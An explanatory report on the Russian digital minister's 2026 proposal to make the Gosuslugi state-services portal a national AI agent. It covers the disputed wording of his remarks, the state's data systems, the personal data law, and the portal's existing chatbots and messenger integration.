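# The proposal to make Gosuslugi Russia's national AI agent

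## What Shadaev proposed and what Gosuslugi is

Gosuslugi is the Russian federal government's online portal for state services. People use its website and mobile app to apply for documents and benefits, pay fines and deal with government agencies. On 27 November 2026 Maksut Shadaev, the minister responsible for the portal, said that it could become a national AI agent, meaning a state-run program that every resident can use and that acts on the user's behalf, such as by filing an application or making a payment. He was speaking in Moscow at AI Journey, the annual artificial intelligence conference of Sber, Russia's largest bank.

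The fullest version of Shadaev's words is in Татар-информ's *Шадаев допустил превращение «Госуслуг» в национального ИИ-агента* (2026), an item in which the Tatarstan news agency Tatar-inform quotes the state news agency TASS. Shadaev said that Gosuslugi "can become that very universal, equidistant agent" and that "There will be a national agent." He gave two reasons. The first was that the state already has the data. He said "we know everything about the user", then immediately corrected this to "not everything, but a lot". The second was that the portal is equidistant (*ravnoudalennyi*) from all the ecosystems, which he said have a "100 percent commercial interest". An ecosystem here is a company's linked set of services, such as a bank, a shop, a taxi app and a messenger, that share one login and direct customers to each other. Sber and the internet company Yandex each have one.

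Press paraphrases of this quotation go further than Shadaev's words. Life.ru's *Шадаев допустил превращение «Госуслуг» в национального ИИ-агента* (2026) described his remark about data as claiming an advantage over commercial ecosystems. As quoted, Shadaev said that the state knows a lot about its users, but not whether it knows more than a bank or a search engine does. It is also a slightly odd boast from a minister who, according to PLUSworld's *Ministry of Digital Development may give up storing data* (2025), said in April 2025 that he wanted Gosuslugi to stop storing any data by 2026.

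### The portal, the ministry and the conference

The portal's official name is the Unified Portal of State and Municipal Services; "Gosuslugi" is a contraction of the Russian for "state services". Users log in through ESIA, the state identity system, and can then apply to many agencies from one place. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Gosuslugi* (2026) credits this "single window" with much of the portal's popularity. The agencies themselves remain separate. The traffic police still issue fines and the interior ministry still issues passports, so a program working inside Gosuslugi could submit a request, but the responsible agency would usually decide on it.

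Gosuslugi keeps gaining functions. In November 2025, Shadaev told a forum of the volunteer search group LizaAlert that users would be able to sign up for alerts about missing people (www1.ru, *Notifications about missing people will appear on "Gosuslugi"*, 2025). On the day of the AI Journey speech, Татар-информ also carried news that owners of electric scooters will have to register them through the portal. Users currently have to search for each service separately, but the government plans to reorganize the portal to group services by need. The update had no date when bne IntelliNews described it in January 2026.

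About 120 million people have confirmed accounts, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia weighs turning Gosuslugi state services portal into social network* (2026), and the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, gave the same figure for users in October 2026. That is most of the adult population in a country of roughly 146 million people. The figure counts accounts, so someone who logs in once a year to pay a fine counts the same as someone who logs in every day. For an agent, confirmation matters more than the total number of accounts. The state has checked who the account holder is, so an application filed from a confirmed account comes from an identified person.

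Shadaev heads the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media, usually called Mintsifry in Russian. It is responsible for Gosuslugi and ESIA, as well as telecoms and the press. It does not run the tax service, the police, the health system, or the banks and shops that handle most everyday errands. The ministry can therefore decide what the portal looks like and what software runs on it, but nearly everything that software would do depends on responses from systems run by others.

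The AI Journey conference, which dates from 2019, ran from 26 to 28 November 2026 at Sber's headquarters. President Vladimir Putin said on the opening day that AI agents were already forming an "agent economy", according to the summary of his speech in Открытые системы's *Путин* (2026). The agent economy was one of the main themes the next day, when Shadaev spoke. *Токен покажет* (2026), from the business daily Коммерсантъ (Kommersant), explains it as an economic model in which AI agents decide for themselves what to buy and sell, look for trading partners and negotiate terms, while a person sets the goals, limits and rules.

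Shadaev proposed a state alternative to commercial agents at a conference hosted by Sber, which sells such agents and is itself an ecosystem in his sense. That makes the word "equidistant" somewhat pointed. On the same day, a Sber group company that develops a platform for creating and managing AI agents signed an agreement with the Federal Competence Centre, which will teach small and medium-sized firms to use them.

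### Assistants and agents

An AI assistant answers questions and guides a user through the steps of a task, while an AI agent receives a goal and takes the steps itself. For example, a driver with a speeding fine can ask an assistant what the fine is for and how to pay it. The assistant will explain and perhaps open the right page, but the driver checks the amount, chooses a card and pays. With an agent, the driver types "pay my fine", and the program finds the fine in the driver's record, prepares the payment and makes it. Whether it asks for confirmation first depends on the limits someone has set for it.

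If an assistant names the wrong fine, the driver has a chance to notice before paying it, whereas an agent without a confirmation step could pay the wrong fine before the driver sees the mistake. Unlike an assistant, an agent also needs access to the driver's account, a way to pay, and some authority to act in the driver's name.

Ukraine already offers this service. In May 2026, *Diia.AI on mobile* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026) announced that people could pay fines in a chat inside Diia, the country's app for state services. The ministry describes the program, Diia.AI, as the world's first national AI agent, so Ukraine was using that label at least half a year before Shadaev used it in November.

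Officials and news outlets use "agent", "assistant" and "helper" loosely. The Ukrainian announcement calls Diia.AI a "fully-fledged personal agent" and, a few lines later, "the assistant". Life.ru, reporting Shadaev's remark about an agent, wrote of a "digital helper". Shadaev himself used "assistant" in June 2026 and "agent" in November, but the different wording is weak evidence that the plan changed.

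The economy minister, Maksim Reshetnikov, made a more useful distinction at the same conference. Коммерсантъ reported that he spoke of moving from agents that for now supplement a person to agents that have certain powers of their own. By that distinction, whether the program can do something that binds the user matters more than its name. None of the reports of Shadaev's November remark describes any action the national agent could take.

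### A possibility or a promise

The news reports disagree about the key sentence. The first, *Шадаев допустил, что "Госуслуги" станут универсальным ИИ-агентом* (2026), came out at 19:30 on the day itself from RIA Novosti, which, like TASS, is a state news agency. It quotes Shadaev as saying that "of course" the ministry thinks Gosuslugi can become "that very universal, equidistant agent, a national one". In this version, he describes what the portal might become in a single sentence, and "national" is just the last adjective.

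Коммерсантъ published *Шадаев допустил преобразование «Госуслуг» в национального ИИ-агента* (2026) twenty-one minutes later. In its version, the first sentence ends after "agent" and is followed by another, "There will be a national agent." Татар-информ printed the same two sentences that evening. The state news site Vesti printed them shortly after midnight in Мамонова's *Шадаев* (2026), which credited them to TASS, and Life.ru printed them an hour later.

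The versions look far apart in English but differ by only a few syllables in Russian. RIA Novosti has *natsionalnym*, an adjective agreeing with the "agent" before it, while the others have *natsionalnyi agent budet*, a complete sentence in the future tense. A reporter typing during a live discussion could easily have turned either one into the other. If Gosuslugi "can become" a national agent, the ministry has expressed confidence in its portal without committing to anything, but "there will be a national agent" sounds like a promise that people can hold the minister to.

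The four outlets that support the promise probably don't settle the matter against the one that differs, because they are unlikely to be independent sources. Татар-информ and Мамонова both name TASS as their source, and the other two print identical wording with the same full stops. Most likely, several newsrooms copied one transcription, while RIA Novosti made its own, which includes an "of course" that the others lack.

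Editors treated the minister's promise as a possibility. Kommersant, Tatar-inform and Life.ru all had the stronger sentence in their copy, but their headlines used the verb *dopustil*, meaning that Shadaev "allowed for" or "did not rule out" the change. Mamonova used "can become". Life.ru also added "in the long run" to its opening line, though no version of the quotation includes it. The site carries a notice that it receives financial support from Shadaev's own ministry, so it had little reason to play him down.

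What Shadaev said next supports the same reading. Right after the disputed words he asked "Why?" and answered that the state knows a lot about the user. That explains why Gosuslugi would be suited to the job, but it is a rather weak explanation of why a national agent is certain to exist, since holding data does not oblige anyone to build anything. Even the stronger sentence, read literally, means only that some national agent will exist. It gives no date and does not name the builder, and the agent's connection to Gosuslugi comes from the sentence before it, the one with "can".

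The news items aren't enough to tell which version is correct, but a recording or full transcript of the session would be. For now, the more cautious reading is better supported. On that reading, Shadaev was stating an ambition, though he may have phrased it as a promise.

### The idea from October 2025 to November 2026

The idea was about a year old by then. In October 2025, according to a line of background in Коммерсантъ, Shadaev said that the ministry was studying whether it could create a national AI agent based on Gosuslugi. The newspaper's summary does not quote him or mention money, a date, a choice of AI model or a law that would let such an agent act.

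The most concrete statement so far came on 4 June 2026, when Shadaev said at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum, the main annual gathering of Russian officials and business, that Gosuslugi had great potential as the basis for a national AI assistant. "We're serious, we are already making a prototype," he added, according to Interfax's *В России создадут национальный ИИ-ассистент на базе "Госуслуг"* (2026). He said he believed in the idea of "one button" that would serve a person's everyday needs. He argued that the state could step in as a "national intermediary player" because the digital ecosystems would compete hard to own that button. He compared the task to building the portal itself, saying that Russia had been the first country to collect all its services in one place, which was hard, and that this would be the same.

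The "one button" makes the proposal much larger if it covers everyday needs as well as state services. An agent for state services would file applications and pay fines. An agent for everyday needs would presumably also order groceries, call a taxi and move money between accounts. Those services belong to the ecosystems from which Shadaev wants to keep his distance, so an "intermediary" between them and users would have to be able to place orders inside them. Shadaev did not say in June which agent he meant, and the word "universal" in November suggests the larger version but does not confirm it. How much data, security and legal authority the agent would need depends heavily on the version.

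On the same day, Interfax reported that Shadaev had named Alice, Yandex's assistant, as the leader among AI assistants in Russia. A state assistant would therefore enter a market that, by his account, one of the ecosystems already leads.

Some headlines in June went further than Shadaev had, the reverse of what happened in November. He had spoken of potential and of a prototype being developed. Interfax's headline was that Russia "will create" a national AI assistant. *Минцифры создаст национального ИИ-ассистента* (2026), in the business daily Vedomosti, said the same of the ministry, and its subtitle said the assistant would appear on Gosuslugi. The Interfax report gives no budget, launch date or legal basis, and it does not name the model inside the prototype or the company building it. Shadaev's wording also leaves unclear how developed the prototype is, which could be anything from a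 set of mocked-up screens to a working service with test users.

In July, the newspaper Izvestia and the news site The Bell reported a different and partly competing plan for the portal. Their unnamed sources said officials were discussing family chats, local communities, news feeds and a rewards system for Gosuslugi under a strategy running to 2035, as bne IntelliNews recounted. The office of Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister who heads the government staff, then told TASS that officials were planning a "universal digital ecosystem" on the portal but had made no final decision, according to Meduza's *Russia plans to add social media features to Gosuslugi government services portal* (2026). That plan is in tension with Shadaev's recommendation, four months later, of Gosuslugi as the one platform outside the ecosystems, made while colleagues in government were considering whether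 to turn it into one.

By the autumn the ministry's published tasks were more modest than either plan. On 30 September a deputy minister, Sergey Tsvetkov, told the ministry's public council that work on AI assistants and agents for Gosuslugi would continue. *На "Госуслугах" появятся ИИ-помощники и агенты* (2026), in the government's official newspaper, Российская газета, lists the tasks he set for 2026: to provide the 50 most popular services through dialogue, and to teach the portal's chatbot, Robot Max, more than 500 new topics. (Robot Max is not MAX, the Russian messenger through which some Gosuslugi functions are available.) Providing a service through dialogue could be assistant work or agent work, depending on whether the user or the program submits the form, which the short article does not specify. The tasks do include a number and a year, which neither of Shadaev's 2026 statements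 does.

At AI Journey in November, Shadaev added the claim about data to what he had said in June and sharpened his argument about the ecosystems. None of the five reports has him mentioning the prototype, which he had described as under way nearly six months earlier. The reports are brief items drawn from a longer discussion, so he may have talked about it and the reporters may have left it out. Still, readers of the Russian press knew no more about the state of the prototype at the end of November than they had in June. The reports also lack the budget, launch date, model and legal basis that were missing in June, including the latest two, published by Vesti and Life.ru on 28 November.

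Shadaev acknowledged the last of those gaps, telling the same session that regulation of the market for AI agents remained a big question. Only РИА Новости reported the remark. Reshetnikov was a little more specific. He said agents that deal directly with each other raise questions of powers, registration and a trusted environment to work in. Коммерсантъ reported on 29 November that his ministry was ready to try out agents with powers under an experimental legal regime. Reshetnikov's example was small-scale state procurement, where the agent would act for a public body rather than for one of Gosuslugi's 120 million users.

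## The user data behind the claimed advantage

Shadaev's first argument for a Gosuslugi agent was that the state already knows a lot about the user. Mamonova, paraphrasing him for Vesti, wrote that the agent could draw on state data to give people all-round help with their tasks. The claim is largely true of official facts, such as a person's passport, children, apartment and taxes, but much weaker for what people buy, look up and want. Even for official facts, "know" is an overstatement, because other agencies keep most of the records and the portal has to request them.

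### How records reach the portal

ESIA, the login system, holds a user's basic data. Government Decree No. 977 (2011), in its March 2024 version, makes the digital development ministry the operator of ESIA and requires the system to include a register of individuals. A confirmed account contains the user's name, date of birth, passport details, phone number and SNILS, a person's number in the pension and social insurance system. ESIA must also update its entries automatically from other state systems, so a new passport number can appear in the account without the user entering it.

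Nearly everything else stays with the agency that created it. For example, the tax service has the income records and the property registry has the ownership records. Under the decree, anyone aged 14 or over can use ESIA to obtain information about themselves from agencies' systems, and parents can do the same for their children. ESIA must also be able to fill in application forms with the information it contains.

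Agencies exchange records through a separate system called SMEV. When a parent applies for a kindergarten place, the local authority can use it to request the birth record instead of making the parent bring a certificate. Agencies can share only some records this way. Government Order No. 1471-r (2012) approved a list of the documents and information that they exchange through SMEV, and the government has amended it repeatedly.

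Government Decree No. 451 (2011) joins the portal, ESIA, SMEV and a national data platform into one infrastructure. One aim is for people to enter information once and for agencies to reuse it. The digital development ministry operates most of the parts, but not the national biometric system or the firearms control system. The infrastructure also includes a school platform and a system for identifying sports fans. The portal can't necessarily read everything in each of these systems.

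In April 2025, Shadaev said he wanted Gosuslugi to store no data. That fits this design, because a portal that can fetch a record when needed has less reason to keep a copy. The design also changes the meaning of his November claim, because an agent built into the portal would have an identity and a set of connections to other systems for each person, rather than one complete file. It could use a record only if the connection worked and the law allowed the request.

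Matching records to the right person is the easier part. *Government databases*, a blog post from ateo.digital, describes how SNILS and INN, the taxpayer number, let agencies link a person's records across tax, pension, health, police, defense and education systems, as well as banks and telecom operators. A blog post is weak evidence of how much linking happens, but the technique is ordinary, because anyone with access to two databases that contain the same personal number can join them.

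Banks and other financial firms can also receive information about a client from state systems through the "digital profile", if the client consents. Someone applying for a loan then doesn't have to bring paper certificates. According to Банк России's *Digital Profile capabilities expanded* (2024), 126 financial institutions, 68 of them banks, were using the profile to offer services to individuals in May 2024, and more than 100 other firms were at some stage of connecting. The profile covered 47 services for individuals at that time.

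A connected bank that belongs to an ecosystem can ask its customer for the same official facts that Gosuslugi would use, and it already has the customer's payment data, which weakens Shadaev's argument somewhat. The central bank describes the digital profile as carrying data from the state to financial firms. The profile doesn't show the state what those firms' customers buy.

### State records and commercial records

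The table below compares the main kinds of state records with the data an ecosystem can hold about the same part of a person's life. The last column covers what a group with a bank, a shop, a search engine and a taxi app could collect, though no single company necessarily has all of it.

| Kind of data | Main keeper in the state | What an agent could learn from it | What an ecosystem might have |
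|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Interior ministry | Who the user is, when a passport expires | Contact details, a passport copy at the bank |
| Family | Civil registry | Marriages, births, parents' names | Shared accounts, purchases for children |
| Property | Property registry | Which homes and land the user owns | Mortgage or rent payments, delivery addresses |
| Vehicles | Traffic police | Which cars stand in the user's name | Fuel, parking and repair payments |
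| Tax | Tax service | Reported income, unpaid tax | Salary payments, daily spending |
| Pension | Social Fund | Work record, pension rights | Savings, how the user spends a pension |
| Health | Clinics and health authorities | Appointments, diagnoses, sick leave | Pharmacy orders, searches about symptoms |
| Education | Schools, universities and ministries | Exam results, diplomas | Online courses, searches for universities |
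| Fines | Traffic police, bailiffs | What the user owes and for what | Payments of earlier fines |

State records have legal weight that commercial data lacks. A bank might guess from fuel purchases that a customer owns a car, but the traffic police have the owner's name on record and issue fines in that name. An agent could do most of the work of filing applications and paying fines with state data alone.

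An everyday agent needs different information. To order groceries well, it should know roughly what the household eats and what it spent last month. To call a taxi, it needs the user's location. Shops, banks, map services and phone operators collect this kind of data constantly in the course of business, whereas a state register usually gets a new entry only when something official happens, and a person can go a year without that.

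The state also receives some data on private transactions. Russian cash registers send electronic copies of receipts to the tax service, but a receipt doesn't normally identify the buyer unless the buyer gave a phone number or email address. From 1 October 2027, according to Semenov's *Одним из следующих этапов развития Госуслуг станет персонализация сервиса* (2026), Gosuslugi is to notify people of any loan in their name, including the lender, amount, interest rate and repayment date. The notice should arrive within 15 minutes after the data are sent to a credit history bureau.

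Grigorenko's office has named a different advantage. In July 2026, it told Российская газета that "every user is reliably verified", as Kapranov's *Госуслуги могут стать универсальной цифровой экосистемой* (2026) reported. This verification distinguishes the portal from a shopping app that anyone can join with a phone number, but much less from a bank, which also has to identify its customers.

So the data are a real advantage for an agent that deals with the state, but the ecosystems probably have better data for the "one button" for everyday needs that Shadaev described in June.

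### A family after a birth

When a couple have their first child, the civil registry records the birth, with the date and the parents' names. That record is enough to trigger maternity capital, a state grant for families with children. Since April 2020 the pension fund, now part of the Social Fund, has used the registry's records to issue certificates for the grant without waiting for parents to apply.

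A means-tested benefit takes more inference. The Social Fund pays a monthly allowance to families with children if their income per head is below the regional subsistence minimum and their property is within set limits. Software could divide the parents' combined reported earnings by the three people in the family, compare the result with the regional threshold, and look up the family's homes and cars. If the family met both conditions, the software could tell the parents that they probably qualify and show them a completed application.

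The word "probably" is necessary because the father may have cash earnings that no employer reported, or the parents may live apart although both are named on the birth record. An agent that treated the registers as complete would promise some families money they can't get and overlook others that qualify.

The registers also help little when the family has to choose. Parents can put maternity capital toward a home, the child's education or the mother's pension, among other things. No register shows which of these they prefer, which parent would rather go back to work first, or whether a kindergarten near the grandmother would suit them better than one near home, so the agent would have to ask. An ecosystem might have clues, such as a month of mortgage searches, but these are often wrong too.

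A search engine or an online shop could also infer the pregnancy months before the civil registry has anything to record. A clinic would have a record by then too, but Russian law protects medical data more strictly. For this family, the state's records are more useful than the shop's for finding money it is owed, but less useful for predicting which stroller it will buy.

### Services without an application

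Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko has made the boldest statements about using such data to act before citizens ask for anything. On 24 September 2026, a Vesti journalist asked him whether Gosuslugi would soon be guessing citizens' thoughts. He replied, "Yes, we are heading there," according to Kondratyeva's *Григоренко заявил, что "Госуслуги" идут к тому, чтобы угадывать мысли граждан* (2026). He gave the more modest example of "life situations", which bundle 15 to 17 separate services around one event, and said the government was adding AI to tailor them to the individual citizen.

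A life situation saves a lot of form-filling, but the user generally has to start it. In August, Grigorenko described it as a set of services provided in response to a single request, according to Samusenko's *Григоренко* (2026). The bundles cover events such as retiring or entering university, and one of the popular ones is for hunting and fishing. In Al-Yusifi's *Григоренко объяснил работу системы жизненных ситуаций на Госуслугах* (2026), he put their number in June at nearly 500, of which 70 were federal and the rest regional. He also said that bundling made services a third faster, a third cheaper and a third simpler. One could check the claims about speed and cost, but it's hard to say what "a third simpler" would mean.

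Some bundles already reuse records as an agent would need to. According to Semenov, the university admission service automatically counts applicants' achievements, such as success in academic olympiads or volunteering. Parents in 87 regions can use the portal to apply for services connected with a birth, a kindergarten place or the first year of school, and to see which benefits they can get.

Proactive services go further by contacting users first. They warn of upcoming deadlines and sometimes prepare a draft application. Semenov's examples are licenses, accreditations and certain professional permits, and the recipients include makers of veterinary medicines, archaeologists and forestry specialists. These are sensible places to begin because a license has an expiry date, so the software needs little more than a calendar to time the notice. Finding a poor family that has never applied for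 anything is much harder, and a mistake there does the family more harm.

Grigorenko discussed that harder job on 15 October, saying that citizens want services offered to them proactively, based on the situation they are in or may be in later (Karymova, *Григоренко*, 2026). AI would process large amounts of information and make suitable offers, including through the messenger MAX. He spoke mostly in the future tense. His working example for benefits was a pilot in three regions that links benefits and discounts to Mir, Russia's national payment card. Karymova doesn't connect the pilot with AI or say how many people have received a benefit through it.

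Proactive services are also in tension with the way records reach the portal. If the portal fetches a record only when the user asks for it, the data can stay with the agencies. To identify people who qualify for a benefit before they ask, software has to check their income, family and property records unprompted, or an agency has to send an alert whenever a relevant record changes. Doing this for 120 million accounts would mean examining many people who turn out to qualify for nothing. An official who promises that the portal will store no data and also anticipate needs has to explain which system will check the records.

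### Errors in the registers

Officials have known for years that the records contain mistakes. A draft concept for a national data management system (2018) listed outdated data and wrong entries in key registers among the problems to solve. Another problem it cited was that citizens could not find out what data the state had about them.

The government approved a final concept in June 2019, in Правительство РФ's *Распоряжение от 3 июня 2019 г. № 1189-р* (2019). On the same day it ordered an experiment on the quality of state data (2019), which was to run from July 2019 to the end of March 2020 and improve the accuracy of the records and the links between them. The digital development ministry was still issuing rules in June 2025, when its Order No. 533 (2025) set out a procedure for managing the quality of state data through the national platform. The procedure is encouraging, but it doesn't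 show how many entries are wrong. An error rate for each register would be far more useful for judging whether an agent could rely on the data.

If, as an illustration, one account in a thousand had a wrong entry that affected a benefit, that would be 120,000 people. A common sort of error might arise when a man sells his car and the buyer is slow to register it, so the records still show the seller as the owner. When he fills in a form himself, he may notice the car and object. He would not have that chance if an agent checked the register and decided without telling him that his family had too many vehicles to qualify, because he wouldn't know he could have applied.

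Decree No. 977 requires ESIA to give people a way to correct inaccurate information in state systems. People can only use it once they discover a mistake, so an agent would need to show which records it relied on, particularly when it concludes that the user is not entitled to something.

### What the personal data law allows

Russia's main law on personal data is Federal Law No. 152-FZ of 2006. It requires anyone who processes personal data to set a specific, lawful purpose in advance. They may use only the data needed for that purpose, and they may not merge databases that serve incompatible purposes. Consent must be specific and informed, and people can withdraw it. Health data are a special category with stricter conditions.

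State bodies can process personal data without consent to carry out their legal duties and to provide state services, including registering people on the portal. An agency normally doesn't need separate consent to check an applicant's income before paying an allowance. Since the end of 2020, the law on state services, No. 210-FZ, has also let agencies prepare a service in advance when an event such as a birth gives grounds for it, and then tell the person that they can request it.

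How these rules apply depends on what the national agent does. If a user asks it to apply for a child allowance, it can plausibly use income records for the same purpose as the agency that decides on the application. Searching everyone's records for unclaimed benefits is less clearly allowed. The rule on advance preparation covers some of this, but only for particular events and services, and a permanent scan for anything that might be useful goes well beyond that.

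On an ordinary reading of the law, the agent would need the user's specific consent or a new law to use the same income records to recommend a mortgage or choose a cheaper supermarket. The tax service collected those records to assess tax, and shopping advice is not a state service. Shadaev's proposal for a "universal" agent therefore raises a legal problem as well as a technical one. A user can give informed consent to sharing last year's income with one bank for one loan, but it is much harder to give specific consent to an agent whose possible tasks are unlimited.

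Asking for consent task by task would solve part of this, and much of what it requires already exists. Under Decree No. 977, ESIA must let people give and withdraw consent to the processing of their data, store those consents, and show people on request when others have exchanged information about them. The government added these functions in December 2020, two years after the draft concept had criticized the opaque use of data. The drawback is that people who have to approve every request soon approve all of them, as they do with cookie banners.

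Under the decree, organizations connected to ESIA need a person's consent to receive their information from the system "unless federal laws provide otherwise". Parliament could therefore give a national agent access to more records without each user's consent. Belyi and Chugunov (2025), of ITMO University in St Petersburg, write more generally in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in E-Government Services* that personal data law can either help or restrict the use of AI in government systems.

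Belyi and Chugunov think digital profiles could support proactive services and faster help in emergencies. They also write that no state has previously had a tool on this scale for processing information about citizens from almost every area of life. They mean this mainly as a description of AI's potential, but it is also a fair summary of critics' concerns. Miroshnichenko and Kharlamova's earlier article *Цифровой профиль физического лица в обеспечении экономической безопасности банка* (2022) examined the risks to confidentiality when citizens' data circulate through digital profiles.

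In July 2026, specialists warned that the plan to expand Gosuslugi with social features would require particular care over confidentiality, and said users should decide for themselves whether to use the new features, according to Lazovsky's *«Госуслуги» могут превратиться в соцсеть с чатами, лентой новостей и достижениями* (2026), which draws on Izvestia. Lazovsky also quotes a general statement on the plan from Grigorenko's press office, which does not address these warnings. The statement presents verified accounts as the portal's advantage, saying they allow more secure interaction between people, business and the state.

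Verified accounts would not remove the concern about confidentiality. Verification helps users be sure who is on the other end of a chat, but it doesn't limit what the portal's operator can read, and it ties everything a user does to a name and a passport. Zamakhina's *"Госуслуги", кибермошенники и искусственный интеллект* (2026) reported Mishustin's instruction in October to strengthen account protection, but that instruction is aimed at outsiders who break in.

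The critics' demand for choice would be harder to meet with an agent than with a chat feature, which people can ignore. An agent that looks for benefits has to draw conclusions about people, such as that a family is poor or a woman is likely to be pregnant. Each conclusion is new personal data that no agency collected. Users could see in ESIA's exchange log that the tax service had sent a record, but not what the agent concluded from it.

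## The AI services Gosuslugi already has and the prototype

A useful agent needs both the state's records and software that can act on them. As of December 2026, Gosuslugi has a chatbot that explains services, some narrower bots that take payments and book appointments, and a separate app for signing documents. Shadaev has announced a prototype of the national assistant, but very little about it is public.

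### Robot Max

Robot Max, Gosuslugi's chatbot, has been answering questions since about 2021. It began as a scripted bot, which looks for key phrases in a question and returns the answer an editor wrote for the matching phrase. Such a bot can handle "replace passport" but not "my passport went through the wash", unless an editor anticipated that wording.

The ministry decided to fix this with a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to interpret and write ordinary sentences. According to Realnoe Vremya's *Ministry of Digital Development reveals details of neural network for State Services*, the ministry planned to add a Russian-speaking model to Robot Max in test mode in 2024, and gave YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat as examples. According to www1.ru (2024), Anton Gorelkin, a member of parliament, ruled out ChatGPT in February 2024 after the media misquoted Shadaev. By June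 the ministry was comparing the Yandex and Sber models in closed tests, and Shadaev expected to present the results that September.

Robot Max now uses language models. Anton Raduzhan, a deputy department director at the ministry, told a round table in the upper house of parliament on 27 October 2026 that the models analyze the context of a question and pick the most relevant answer, even if the question is worded confusingly. Artemov's *Искусственный интеллект в госуправлении будет анализировать контекст запросов* (2026), in the parliamentary newspaper, describes this as a move away from rigid keyword search. It does not name the models, so it's unclear whether Yandex or Sber won the comparison, or whether the ministry uses both.

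The word "pick" suggests that the model mostly works out what the user wants and then finds a suitable text that officials have already approved. Officials also talk about adding "topics" to Robot Max, which fits this reading. This design would be sensible because a model that writes freely about benefit rules will sometimes invent one, but it would limit the bot to topics that someone has added.

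Tyumen, a region in western Siberia, added several functions to the Gosuslugi robot Max in August 2026. According to Вслух.ру's *У робота Макса на госуслугах появились новые функции для тюменцев* (2026), residents can type "lay utility lines" to get the approval procedure, a list of documents and step-by-step instructions for applying on Gosuslugi. Publishing exact phrases is a little odd because the bot no longer relies on keywords, but the region may have meant them as examples.

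After answering a question about a service, Robot Max takes the user straight to the online form, according to the same site's *Робот Макс теперь консультирует тюменцев на сайтах органов власти и МФЦ* (2026). The user then has to check and submit the form. Tyumen's descriptions of this fairly limited assistant don't mention it filing an application, making a payment or finding out why an earlier application has stalled.

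The ministry's plan to provide the 50 most popular services through dialogue could change that, but with three months of 2026 left, Tsvetkov still listed it as a task for the year. By August, people in Kazakhstan could already obtain 50 services by chat, according to Rostislav Konyashkin, the country's first vice minister for AI, in gov.kz's *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT*. The comparison is rough, because a "service" can be anything from a certificate to a company registration.

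Российская газета reported that Tsvetkov also wants to put 1,200 Robot Max widgets on the websites of federal and regional agencies and have the bot pass people's queries to the agencies. Tyumen's government sites had the widget by 1 October. For now, the widgets only let Robot Max explain things on more websites, but an agent could later use the same chat windows.

### Figures on use and errors

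The ministry told Realnoe Vremya that Robot Max was answering 1.5 million requests a day. That national figure predates the language model and probably counts individual messages rather than the problems people wanted to solve.

More recent figures come from the regions. The Volgograd government counted more than 50,000 consultations between August 2025 and mid-November 2026, according to *Робот Макс провел более 50 тысяч консультаций для волгоградцев на Госуслугах* (Армутян, 2026). People viewed information about appointments at public service centers over 20,000 times and asked about an extra benefit for a first child 16,500 times. If these counts are comparable with the total, the two topics made up nearly three-quarters of it. Tyumen's informatization department counted more than 58,000 queries on regional portals since the bot launched there in 2025.

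Volgograd's total amounts to only about 100 consultations a day in a region of more than two million people. It presumably covers only regional topics, so it isn't comparable with the ministry's 1.5 million, and adding up the regions' totals wouldn't give a national one.

There is even less information on whether the answers are right. The Volgograd government says that 95% of ratings were positive, but not how many people left one. A user may also rate a clear answer highly and learn that it was wrong only when the agency rejects their application weeks later. None of these officials gives an error rate or the share of queries that the bot resolved.

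An error rate would matter much more for an agent than for a chatbot, because mistakes compound over a series of steps. If a task takes ten steps and the software gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole task correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%. Software that is right 95% of the time could therefore make a decent chatbot but be unusable as an agent for long tasks.

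A score for Robot Max from outside researchers would be more useful than a satisfaction rate from a regional press service. Elizaveta Dyakova and Anna Sanina, of the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, designed a way to rate government chatbots after reviewing seven existing indexes and methodologies, including those of the UN and the OECD. Their method is described in HSE's *Index of AI assistants of public authorities*.

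### Gosuslugi inside MAX

The messenger MAX, launched in March 2025, had more than 130 million registered users by October 2026, Mishustin said. The Gosuslugi chatbot on MAX sends notifications about doctor's appointments, applications and fines. Users can also check and pay fines in the chat, according to the Ministry of Ecology of Tatarstan's *The Public Services portal is now available in the MAX messenger* (2025).

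Tatarstan's regional bot does more. By October 2025, residents could use it to submit meter readings, book doctor's appointments, and pay taxes, utility bills and kindergarten fees, according to the Ministry of Ecology of Tatarstan's *GosPrompt AI assistant to be launched in the MAX messenger in Tatarstan* (2025). The region also planned to add GosPrompt, an AI adviser with its own knowledge base, by March 2026.

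The national figures below date from 28 January 2026 and come from the Tatarstan Ministry of Justice's *Gosuslugi are now available in the MAX messenger* (2026). The Digital ID in the table is a code that users show on their phones to prove their age in a shop.

| Function in MAX | Reported use |
|---|---|
| Notifications about the status of services | More than 160 million sent |
| Chatbot of the public service centers | 1.6 million users |
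| Appointments made through MAX | Almost 540,000 |
| "Gosuslugi My School" | Almost 2 million users |
| Digital IDs | More than 1.5 million created |
| Shops that accept a Digital ID | 40,000 |
| Purchases with a Digital ID | 600,000 |

At that point people mainly used MAX to receive messages from the state. The state had sent about 300 notifications for every appointment made. Many shops accepted the Digital ID, but people had used it for an average of only 15 purchases per shop. These figures are ten months old, and MAX has grown a lot since, so current use is probably higher.

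The payment bots can complete a transaction, which Robot Max apparently can't, but they offer a fixed set of functions, and the user has to know which one to choose. An agent would have to combine the abilities of both, working out from an ordinary sentence that the user wants to pay a fine and then calling the function that pays it.

MAX also includes GigaChat, a general AI model that users can ask to draft texts, create images or transcribe voice messages, according to the Ministry of Digital Development of Tatarstan's *Ilya Nachvin informs about the development of Max messenger at a briefing*. Officials have not described any connection between GigaChat and the program in MAX that can pay a traffic fine.

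MAX would probably be one of the main places where people talk to a national agent. In August 2026 Shadaev said that Gosuslugi would not get its own messenger and that MAX would stay permanently, according to Chernikov's *«Госуслуги» не станут мессенджером — «MAX останется с нами навсегда», заявил глава Минцифры* (2026). His ministry was then preparing a concept for developing the portal as a social media platform.

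### Goskey and the shared platform

Goskey is the state's mobile app for signing documents electronically. An agency or company sends a document to the app, and the user opens it, reads it and confirms. The app then calculates a signature from the document's contents and the user's secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that key and that nobody has altered the document since. There are two kinds of signature, with different legal force. Users need only a confirmed Gosuslugi account to get the simpler kind, while the stronger one requires a further identity check, such as using the phone to read the chip in a biometric passport.

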